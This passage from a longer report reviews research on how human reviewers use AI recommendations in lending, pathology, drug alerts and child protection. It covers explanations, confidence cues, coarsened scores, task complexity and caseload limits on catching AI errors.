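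In lending, nobody can check whether a borrower will default when the loan decision is made, so a bank shouldn't assume from the radiology results that its senior staff will catch a wrong prediction. But a loan officer can check some of the facts behind the prediction, and knowing the borrower's business should help. The Zhejiang loan officers' worse performance in industries they had little experience of is consistent with this.

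## Transparency: explanations, confidence signals and the form of a score

A loan officer can check the facts behind a prediction only if the software shows them. It can also show how confident the model is, how often it has been right before, or its score in a simpler form. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference on average. But each disclosure lets a reviewer do something different, and one may help where another misleads.

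### What the software can show

In the bakery example, the software recommends declining the application. If it lists its main reasons, such as last spring's fall in sales, the officer can compare them with what they know about the roadworks. Without the reasons, the officer can't tell whether the fall in sales influenced the recommendation at all.

A confidence level shows where private information can change the answer. Suppose 90 percent of the software's refusals are right. It gives three quarters of them high confidence, and 98 percent of those are right. It gives the rest low confidence, and only 66 percent of those are right. Suppose the officer also knows of a temporary cause that is 15 times as common among wrong refusals as among right ones. The officer should override a low-confidence refusal, where the odds that the software is right were about two to one before considering that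 cause, but not a high-confidence refusal, where they were 49 to one. This works only if the stated confidence matches the real error rate, and GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its errors in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

A track record, such as "right in nine of ten past cases", gives the officer a starting point for those odds. It can correct the officer's trust in the software if that trust is far too high or too low. But a single figure is the same for every applicant, so it cannot help the officer choose which refusals to override. A record for each type of case is more useful because it lets the officer be more suspicious of some types of refusal, such as those of seasonal businesses.

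Changing the form of a score adds no information. A bank could display the same model's output as "38 percent chance of repayment", "below 50 percent" or an amber light. The last two contain less information than the percentage, but they may still lead to better decisions if people misread percentages.

### Why a cruder score can help

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) works out when this happens. *Coarsening* means sorting the AI's scores into a few categories and showing the reviewer only the category. It is *calibrated* if the designer chooses the category boundaries to produce the best decisions.

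A loan specialist might read an application, form a view, and then see the AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. A specialist who combined the two perfectly would always do best with the exact estimate. But many specialists give the AI too little weight, so at some scores they refuse a loan that a perfect reasoner would approve.

Coarsening merges those scores with higher ones, at which the specialist would approve the loan anyway. A specialist who sees only "above 50 percent" responds to the average of all the scores above 50. That average is stronger evidence than a score of 60, so the specialist also approves the applicants with a 60. The specialist can no longer tell a 60 from a 90, but this does no harm if approval is the right decision for both. The method does not deceive the specialist, because the specialist knows where the cut-off is.

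Suppose, for example, that the AI scores 400 applicants, giving 100 of them each a score of 10, 40, 60 and 90 percent, and that the scores are accurate. The specialist has no information that the AI lacks, so the best policy is to approve everyone with a 60 or a 90. But all the applications look weak to the specialist, who puts each applicant's chance of repayment at 30 percent. The specialist averages this with the AI's score and approves the application if the result is above 50.

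With the exact scores, the specialist averages 30 and 60 for the applicants with a 60, gets 45, and refuses them. For the applicants with a 90, the average is 60, and the specialist approves them. With a cut-off at 50, the applicants above it have an average score of 75, so the specialist averages 30 and 75, gets 52.5, and approves them all.

| What the specialist sees | Scores the specialist approves | Correct decisions out of 400 |
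|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 90 | 280 (70%) |
| Above or below 30 | None | 200 (50%) |
| Above or below 50 | 60 and 90 | 300 (75%) |
| Above or below 70 | 90 | 280 (70%) |

The cut-off at 30 does badly because "above 30" includes applicants who scored 40. This makes the message too weak to overcome the specialist's doubts, even about applicants who scored 90.

### Where to put the cut-off

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut-off is usually close to what they call the *AI-only boundary*. This is the score at which someone who had only the AI's estimate would switch from refusing to approving. Let s be the chance of repayment, G the gain from a loan that the borrower repays and L the loss from one that the borrower doesn't. Approval is worthwhile if sG > (1 − s)L, which gives:

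s > L/(G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the boundary is 50 percent. If a default costs the bank five times as much as a good loan earns, the boundary is about 83 percent.

Moving the cut-off changes the recommendation for applicants whose scores are near it. It also changes how strong each recommendation seems, and therefore which specialists follow it. The AI-only cut-off is close to the best choice if a small move hardly affects who follows the recommendation, and if the cases in which specialists follow it are fairly typical. Dreyfuss and Hoong expect both conditions to hold in many real settings, since few people would react differently to a cut-off of 52 than to one of 50.

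A cut-off can still do harm sometimes. If the applications in the example looked even weaker and the specialist put the chance of repayment at 15 percent, "above 50" would no longer persuade the specialist to approve an application. The specialist would refuse everyone and get only 200 decisions right, compared with 280 using the exact scores. A cut-off at 70 would bring the number back to 280. But a bank can't choose a new cut-off for each application, so whether coarsening helps overall depends on how often each situation arises.

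### The experiment with loan specialists

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, 149 American loan specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records showed whether each applicant had repaid on time. The specialists had worked in lending for 12 years on average. The applications listed the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. The researchers trained the AI on data from 300,000 applicants.

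After a practice round, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, which came in random order. Every correct approval or refusal earned ten cents, so the AI-only boundary was 50 percent.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and the AI's exact estimate | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 30% | 68.8% |
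| Application and whether the estimate was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 70% | 66.6% |

The cut-off at 50 percent raised accuracy by 4 points over the exact estimate and by 6 points over the application alone. Adjusting for which applications the specialists happened to see reduced the gain over the exact estimate to 2.9 points, which was still statistically significant. The exact estimate was not significantly better than no AI. Simplicity alone does not explain the gain, since the other two cut-offs were just as simple and did not help.

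Most of the improvement came from specialists approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused. The effect was strongest when their own estimate was between 34 and 66 percent. They also decided about 7 percent faster than with the exact estimate, taking 42.6 seconds per application.

Less experienced specialists gained more from the AI. Without it, they were 8 points less accurate than their more experienced colleagues, and with it they closed about half of that gap. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that the less experienced specialists were more willing to listen to the AI. Men also gained much more than women (9.5 points against 2.6, comparing the 50 percent cut-off with no AI), although both groups were about equally accurate without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong compared many subgroups, so some of these differences may not hold elsewhere.

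The specialists did not all want the display that worked best. When the researchers offered them a choice, 69 chose the exact estimate, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI at all. Many would also have set the cut-off above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this may reflect the specialists' training, which often emphasises picking out clearly good applicants.

Even with the best display, the specialists scored well below the 82 percent they would have reached by approving every applicant rated above 50 and refusing the rest. Approving every applicant would have scored 66 percent. In the terms used earlier, coarsening achieved augmentation but not synergy, because the specialists' overrides still introduced more errors than they corrected.

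### What a cut-off hides from a reviewer with private information

The specialists could have outperformed the AI only by luck, because it had every fact on the application and they had no other information. Their own estimates did not help to predict repayment once the researchers took the AI's estimate into account. Their best option was to follow the AI, and the 50 percent cut-off encouraged them to do so.

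A reviewer who has information the AI lacks needs to know how strong the evidence behind the AI's recommendation is. Suppose family guarantees are five times as common among loan applicants who repay as among those who don't, and an officer learns in an interview that an applicant has one. If the AI estimated a 40 percent chance of repayment, the guarantee raises it to 77 percent, and the officer should approve the loan. If the AI estimated 10 percent, the guarantee raises it only to 36 percent, and the officer should refuse.

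An officer who sees only "below 50 percent" cannot tell these applicants apart. If the two scores are equally common, the officer's best estimate is 62.5 percent for both. The officer will therefore approve both, although almost two thirds of those with the lower score will fail to repay. Here the cut-off leads an officer who reasons well to make worse decisions. It might still help a reviewer who misreads percentages, and the balance between these effects will differ between jobs.

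One compromise is to use more categories. The automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages from lenders, sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". A middle category can direct an officer to the cases where a private fact is most likely to matter. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test three categories in this experiment. In 2025 they were running further experiments with reviewers who have information the AI lacks, such as interviews.

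Coarsening does not always help, even without private information of this kind. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that it was no better than showing the full prediction in a fact-checking experiment with online participants, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Those participants gave the AI too little weight, as the loan specialists did, and made less effort when its confidence was high. A simpler score therefore may not help even when people underweight the AI. The form of coarsening differed between the two experiments, since the fact-checkers saw the average score for each category, while the loan specialists saw only whether the score was above or below the cut-off. The participants and task also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

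### Caseworkers who ignore the middle of the scale

Reviewers may also simplify a score themselves. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, did this by disregarding scores in the middle of the scale, according to a study of their discussions by Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues.

A worker screening reports about children can reasonably give a high risk score more weight than a middling one. If a score of 10 out of 20 is about as common among children who later come to harm as among those who don't, it should not change the worker's mind. A score of 20 might be many times as common among children who come to harm, which would justify a second look at a report that seemed minor.

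When workers simplify a score informally, they have no agreed boundaries. One worker might regard 15 as high while a colleague counts only 19 or above, and neither boundary necessarily leads to the best decisions. Allegheny County's "High Risk Protocol" sets an official boundary, but it also makes overrides harder, so any effect may not come from the simpler display.

Official boundaries can also turn small differences in score into opposite messages. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues compared often disagreed about the same applicant. If one model gave an applicant a 5 and the other a 6, an officer would probably react to both scores in much the same way. But if the university displayed only "above 5" or "5 and below", the choice of model would reverse the message.

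Douglas County caseworkers complained that the algorithm put too much weight on past records and on particular risk factors. Showing the reasons for a score might address this complaint, because a worker could then see whether old records had produced it, but a simpler display would not. However, the study observed how workers used an existing tool and did not test different displays. The best field evidence on showing reasons comes from lending.

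### Reasons that contradict each other

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the lending experiment that Lu described in the ASU News interview. Loan evaluators first judged each application themselves, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

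The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone. Such synergy is unusual when the algorithm is already highly accurate. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

In the ASU News interview, Lu says that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but were more selective about when they did. They became better at noticing when the reasons were inconsistent. For example, software might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among the main factors. An evaluator can see that this recommendation deserves a closer look without knowing whether the applicant will repay.

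If the override rate barely changes but more of the overrides are right, the catch rate rises and the false override rate falls. An employer that monitored only the override rate would miss the improvement. According to Lu, the collaboration mainly reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted.

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their approach to a decision differed from the algorithm's, but this did not make the collaboration more valuable. Inconsistent reasons were a better signal because they were associated with actual mistakes.

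However, Lu's summary of the research, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that disclosing reasons made the collaboration less valuable when evaluators had limited information about the applicant, and more valuable when they had rich information. Evaluators with little information have little to compare the reasons with, so a plausible but wrong reason may persuade them.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Neither extra information nor explanations alone enabled evaluators to improve on the machine, but with both they significantly reduced the default rate. The combination prompted them to rethink and connect new details with facts they had overlooked, some of which could correct the machine's mistakes. The two papers share two authors and both concern lending, so the second confirms the first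 less strongly than a result from an unrelated team would.

### Physicians and a traffic light

Earlier evidence from medicine was less encouraging. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a randomised survey experiment, found that explanations did not help clinicians recognise that a model was biased. An explanation can show what influenced a model but leave the clinician unsure whether it should have. Interpreting the explanation may also require more knowledge of how models go wrong than most clinicians have.

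A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings instead of explanations. In it, 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

The trial compared physicians who saw only the recommendations with physicians who also saw two cues. One cue was ChatGPT's track record, measured by its accuracy on a benchmark. The other was specific to the case and combined a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families, rather than using ChatGPT's own confidence.

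Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the similar trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. If the errors in the newer trial did about as much damage, the cues prevented roughly half of it. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians, and the confidence interval is wide.

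The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, and it probably made ChatGPT look too reliable in a set of cases where half the recommendations contained errors. If the physicians became better at choosing which recommendations to reject, the traffic light was probably the main reason.

Planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than real ones. Language models are trained on similar material, so they may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation. Errors are also much rarer in practice than in this trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, only about one red light in nine is a false alarm. If 5 percent are wrong, 70 percent of red lights are false alarms,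 and physicians may start to ignore them.

### Agreement as persuasion

A cue can also persuade people without helping them detect errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI. The AI combined separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments.

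The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants who saw that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. When the assessments disagreed, participants who saw them behaved much as if they had not.

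In most real systems, agreement between separate assessments probably is a sign that the advice is right, so relying on it is reasonable. People's failure to react to disagreement is more worrying, because a designer might display the assessments separately to make people look again when they conflict. A hospital that shows its radiologists one AI assessment of the scan and another of the patient's record should check whether conflicts between the two change what the radiologists do.

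### Explaining a refusal to the applicant

Explanations can also make particular errors harder to catch. The best evidence comes from an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, but its participants were consumers rather than reviewers. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they had applied for credit. Participants saw an applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

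Each participant judged five decisions, of which two were correct and three were wrongful refusals. One refusal resulted from a data error in which the algorithm recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm relied entirely on a single debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out important facts, including an income of £280,000.

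The researchers randomly assigned one of four explanations to each person. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from, and how the applicant compared with past applicants. A second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with each factor's importance and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. There was no group without an explanation.

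| Share of participants who judged the decision correctly | Available data | Combined explanation | Combined explanation with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal due to wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal due to overreliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 36% | 31% |

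The average catch rate, measured in the same way as a reviewer's, was 73 percent with the list of available data and 61 percent with the combined explanation and the rule. The false override rate was about 5 percent with both. The more detailed explanation therefore made people worse at catching errors and no better at accepting correct decisions.

People did not notice this. With the baseline explanation, 72 percent felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and the share was 4 to 6 points higher with the other explanations. The other explanations also made people more likely to say they had enough information. A bank that asked its customers which explanation they preferred would probably choose one that made them worse at spotting flawed logic.

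Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it was a good rule, but the experiment did not test why the explanations had different effects. They also suggest that the baseline made the data error slightly harder to find because it listed more items.

The two logic errors are also less clear-cut than the data error. The researchers called those refusals wrong because the decisions did not match the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. But a lender might reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt collection account despite a high income, so some participants who accepted these refusals may have had a defensible view.

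Loan officers know more about lending than consumers, so they may be better at recognising a bad rule. But they work for the bank that wrote the rule, and their job may include checking that the software followed bank policy. An officer who checks only this could accept a badly designed rule as readily as the consumers did.

### When an explanation helps

Explanations seem to help most when they let the reviewer verify the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance on AI better than whether they had an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong outputs specifically, as Lu's loan evaluators did.

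This would explain much of the difference between the lending experiments and the FCA's. The loan evaluators with rich information could compare the algorithm's reasons with the applicant's file. The consumers could make the same comparison for the data error, and over 90 percent of them caught it. When they saw the decision rule, they could check that the algorithm had applied it, but that did not show that the applicant was a bad risk.

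The same list of reasons can therefore help one reviewer and merely persuade another. A reviewer who never sees the applicant's file cannot verify a reason such as "unstable income", however clearly the software presents it. Reviewers may also need practice in judging which reasons accompany errors, and one analysis suggests that explanations help only when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Applicants may have a legal right to an explanation, so a bank may have to provide one even if it doesn't improve its officers' decisions.

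In medicine, clinicians can sometimes check the AI's answer itself. A highlighted region on a head scan shows a radiologist where to look for blood, which a bare "87 percent chance of haemorrhage" does not. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI's individual findings on an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves.

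An explanation of a default forecast can help a loan officer spot a wrong input or a contradiction. Beyond that, the officer has to rely on how often such forecasts have been right, so a well-calibrated confidence level or the forecasts' track record for similar borrowers is likely to be more useful than a longer explanation.

In child protection, a call screener cannot check whether a court will remove a child within two years, but could check that a high score comes mainly from reports about an adult who has since left the household. Neither the trial by Grimon and Mills nor the study of the Douglas County transcripts tested whether showing workers the reasons behind a score would help them recognise when it was wrong.

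## Task complexity, time pressure and caseload

A call screener who wants to know why a family's risk score is high has to read the history behind it. That takes longer for a family with twenty earlier reports than for a family with one, and other calls may be waiting. How well a reviewer can check a recommendation therefore depends on how complex the case is and how busy the reviewer is, as well as on what the software shows.

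### What makes a case complex

A case is more complex if it has more cues (separate facts that bear on the decision), if the cues interact, and if the outcome stays uncertain even when someone knows every cue.

A lender considering a car loan might look at the applicant's income, credit score and debts, the price and age of the car, and the length of the loan. These six cues interact if, for example, a long loan is safe for a new car but risky for an old one. Six cues form 15 pairs that could interact, and twelve form 66. Uncertainty is a separate source of difficulty. If 30 percent of applicants with identical files default, nobody can predict more than 70 percent of these outcomes correctly from the file alone.

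Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, measured the complexity of the tasks in 127 papers on human-AI decisions. They adapted an older framework by Robert Wood, which counts a task's cues, its steps, and any changes in either during the task. Excluding some outliers, the tasks averaged 6.9 cues, and very few of the researchers had considered complexity when designing their tasks. The AI's prediction and any explanation of it both count as cues, so an explanation meant to make a decision easier also gives the reviewer more to process.

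Their count of steps treats every case in an experiment as another step, so 50 short cases score as more complex than one long one. This mixes complexity with *caseload*, the number of cases a person has to decide in a given period. A heavy caseload usually creates *time pressure*, a limit on how long the person can spend on each case, but a surgeon with one patient and two minutes is under time pressure despite a light caseload. *Difficulty* depends on the person as well as the case. A loan with twelve interacting cues is equally complex for a trainee and a veteran, but more difficult for the trainee.

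### More reason to rely on the AI, less ability to check it

As tasks get more complex, reviewers become less accurate on their own, which gives them more reason to follow the AI, but they also become less able to tell when it is wrong.

The earlier model of skill and confidence shows how these effects combine. With p for the AI's accuracy, s for the reviewer's accuracy alone and w for the share of disagreements in which the reviewer overrides the AI, it gives:

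joint accuracy = p + w(s − p)

Suppose a loan officer would be right on 85 percent of simple loans and the AI on 80 percent. If the officer overrides the AI in half of their disagreements, accuracy rises from 80 to 82.5 percent. On complex loans, suppose the officer's accuracy falls to 65 percent and the AI's to 75 percent. Overriding at the same rate then lowers accuracy from 75 to 70 percent, while overriding in only a fifth of disagreements would lower it to 73 percent.

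How often a loan officer should override the AI on complex loans depends on whose accuracy falls further. The officer's probably falls further when the complexity comes from many recorded numbers interacting, but the AI's may fall further when the applicant's circumstances are unusual and missing from the file, and the officer should then override it more often.

### Planning a trip with an unreliable AI

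*Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024) describes an experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju in which 258 online participants planned trips that would take little time and money. They had to consider four, eight or twelve constraints, such as fares, traffic and weather. Some planned a trip for the same day and saw exact values, while others planned one for two weeks later and saw ranges and probabilities. Three times, each person chose a route, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was wrong once.

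| Average per participant | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Exact values | Uncertain values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final choice was right | 79% | 58% | 61% | 72% | 60% |
| Switched to the AI's route after disagreeing with it | 18% | 26% | 34% | 22% | 31% |
| Switched from a wrong first choice when the AI was right | 22% | 33% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Kept a right first choice when the AI was wrong | 64% | 34% | 38% | 50% | 40% |

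In these figures, with more constraints, people accepted more of the AI's right suggestions but also gave up more of their own right answers. Uncertainty had similar effects, although the fall from 50 to 40 percent in the last row could be due to chance. People's stated trust in the AI did not change significantly with complexity or uncertainty, even though their reliance did.

The AI alone was right 67 percent of the time. People whose task had four constraints did better than that, so they achieved synergy. People whose task had eight or twelve would have done better by accepting every AI suggestion.

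Uncertainty made people worse at resolving disagreements with the AI when the task had four or eight constraints, but better when it had twelve. Salimzadeh suggests that people facing both twelve constraints and uncertainty stopped trying to work out the answer and followed the AI, which brought their accuracy close to the AI's.

Accuracy also fell with complexity when people could discuss the task. In a similar experiment, 256 people worked in pairs, and the pairs were right 79 percent of the time with four constraints and 62 percent with eight, much like the individuals. This gives some reason to doubt that size alone protects a team such as Colorado's from complexity, though results from pairs of strangers planning a trip are weak evidence about a team of five social workers.

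These tasks resemble professional work only in part. Anyone with enough patience can calculate the answer for a trip with exact values, as a clerk can check the arithmetic in a benefit claim. The uncertain trips are closer to lending, where the outcome is not known when the decision is made. But the researchers made the constraints independent of each other, so the experiment could not test interactions between cues, which probably cause much of the difficulty in assessing a real loan file. The participants were also lay people, who earned a bonus of 20 pence per right answer, whereas an experienced loan officer can recognise a familiar combination of twelve facts at a glance. The AI was equally accurate at every level of complexity, which is unlikely in practice.

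### Car loans, simple and complex

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) provides evidence on how complexity affects people and software in real decisions. It covers about two million applications that a large American car lender assigned at random to a human underwriter or a fully automated system, and the roughly 140,000 loans that resulted.

The automated loans earned a profit of about 29 percent of the amount invested, compared with 26.4 percent for the human ones. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, and their interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

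Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be, given the borrower, the car and the terms, which they estimated from more than 15 years of earlier loans. This measure captures the uncertainty of the outcome more directly than the number of cues does. The machine's lead over the underwriters grew with complexity. Its profit was about 4.2 points higher than theirs for borrowers who had both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points higher for everyone else. According to *Rise of the Machines*, the version published in 2025, the underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but on complex ones the underwriters' results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable.

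This and the Zhejiang loan officers' poor performance with borrowers who had loans elsewhere both fit the idea that people struggle to combine many facts. But the lender's own rules may explain part of the gap. In their online appendix, Jansen and colleagues show that underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, whereas the machine put the risk factors into an equation. Borrowers in the same tier can carry quite different risks, and an underwriter who noticed this may have had little room to act on it. The underwriters also seem to have favoured risky loans just below a cut-off in the lender's rules, where they could offer better terms and win more business, which is a problem of incentives more than of complexity.

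The experiment compared people with full automation, so it doesn't show what the underwriters would have done if they had seen the machine's recommendation. In the formula's terms, it suggests that s falls faster than p as these loans become more complex. If so, an underwriter who habitually overrides the machine would do the most damage on the hardest cases, which a manager would be most inclined to send to a human.

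The pandemic reversed this pattern. The extra defaults that Khoei found at fully automated car lenders were concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes and credit scores, broadly the same group for whom the machine outperformed people by the most in the earlier experiment. Software seems to handle many interacting cues better than people do, as long as the cues keep their usual meaning.

### Pathologists against a countdown

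The best recent medical evidence on time pressure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists usually do this by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary widely. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

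The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues found that AI brought experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample closer to the truth on average, but led to slightly more errors than it corrected at a threshold that matters to patients. One form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7 percent), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side.

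The 7 percent is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the catch rate can't be calculated from it. It may also overstate the AI's influence. Someone who estimates 24 percent one week may say 27 percent two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI.

The experts made 19 of these harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The changes were more severe with the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few estimates and a wide spread in both groups, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without, a statistically significant difference.

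Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists in a hospital rarely face a countdown. Their time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and they can spend ten minutes on a puzzling one and hurry through the next five. A countdown removes that choice, but the experiment also lacks the fatigue of a long day, so it could overstate or understate the effect of a real backlog.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

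Hospitals have long dealt with software that interrupts people too often. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the record system may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can change the prescription or dismiss the warning. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and would not count as AI today, but the doctor still acts as a reviewer.

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research that found override rates between 49 and 96 percent, depending on the health system, with a median of 87 percent. It also cites a finding that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. At one academic hospital, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four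 significant alerts per admission. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm.

Habit seems to be only part of the explanation, judging by more recent figures. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024 for patients whose genes make them slow to break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the alerts overall and 40 percent in 2024. The override rate ranged from 4 percent in emergency care to 57 percent in rheumatology, where many patients depend on these drugs.

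Nearly all the overrides, 845 of 882, were for patients with a previous record of such a drug. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts for those patients and only about 4 percent of the alerts for everyone else. If clinicians were dismissing alerts without reading them, the two rates should be much closer. Many probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. They may have had sound private information, or they may have underestimated a risk that builds up over time.

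Busy people tend to choose the quicker response, which may explain both why doctors with alert fatigue ignore the software and why the pathologists moved towards it. Dismissing an alert usually takes one click, while acting on it means finding another drug. With a proposed diagnosis or a recommended refusal, accepting takes one click and disagreeing takes more work. If this explanation is right, a heavy caseload leads people to rely too little on warnings and too much on recommendations, and an employer can predict which problem to expect by checking which response is quicker.

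### Seconds per claim

In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already flagged the claims because the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. A class action filed in California that July relies on the same figure. Cigna has said that the software is a simple tool for matching codes and does not use AI.

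Approving 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than three weeks' work for one doctor. At two minutes each, it would take 10,000 hours, which is about what 30 doctors could work full time in the two months. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have checked individual cases before approving them, whatever kind of software selected the claims.

Comparable figures for public benefits, such as how long officials spend on each suspected overpayment, are harder to find. Colorado's child-protection teams have a few minutes for each family, which is at least enough for a discussion. Agencies could check whether their staff have time to review cases by recording when a reviewer opens each one and when they decide it. These records would identify cases decided too quickly for anyone to have read the file, though they couldn't prove that reviewers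 read the rest.

### What happens as the caseload grows

Suppose a benefits agency has five reviewers who work eight hours a day, which gives them 2,400 minutes in total. Its software is right 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that with unlimited time the reviewers would catch 60 percent of its errors, and that with two minutes per case they catch half as many. One simple formula with these properties, where t is the number of minutes per case, is:

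catch rate = 60% × t/(t + 2)

| Cases per day | Time per case | AI errors | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10 minutes | 12 | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 1,200 | 2 minutes | 60 | 30% | 18 | 42 |
| 4,800 | 30 seconds | 240 | 12% | 29 | 211 |
| 24,000 | 6 seconds | 1,200 | 3% | 34 | 1,166 |

As the caseload grows, the software makes more errors and the reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Under this formula, the team can catch at most 36 errors a day, however many cases arrive. The numbers depend on the assumptions, and the example leaves out false overrides, but any team with fixed hours will reach some such limit.

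Better software helps less than one might expect. If the agency moved from 240 cases a day to 4,800 and its software improved from 95 to 99 percent accuracy, the software would make 48 errors a day. The reviewers would catch about 6 of them, as they did before, and 42 would get through instead of 6. The share of wrong decisions would still fall from 2.5 to 0.9 percent, so the average claimant would be better off. But human review would contribute little to that result, because it would correct only about an eighth of the software's errors instead of half.

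Reviewing only the difficult cases also leaves more time for each. Suppose the AI is 95 percent accurate and so makes 240 errors in 4,800 cases, and that 160 of those errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the cases, such as claimants with irregular earnings. Reviewing only those 480 cases would allow five minutes for each. The reviewers would catch about 69 errors instead of 29, but they would have no chance of catching the 80 errors in the other cases.

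Hiring more reviewers also works, but it is slow. Khoei found that car lenders with both human and automated underwriting sent a larger share of loans to their human underwriters after the pandemic began. The shift was small because the underwriters could not take on much more work and the lenders could not quickly hire and train more.

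## Whether reviewers find out when the AI was wrong

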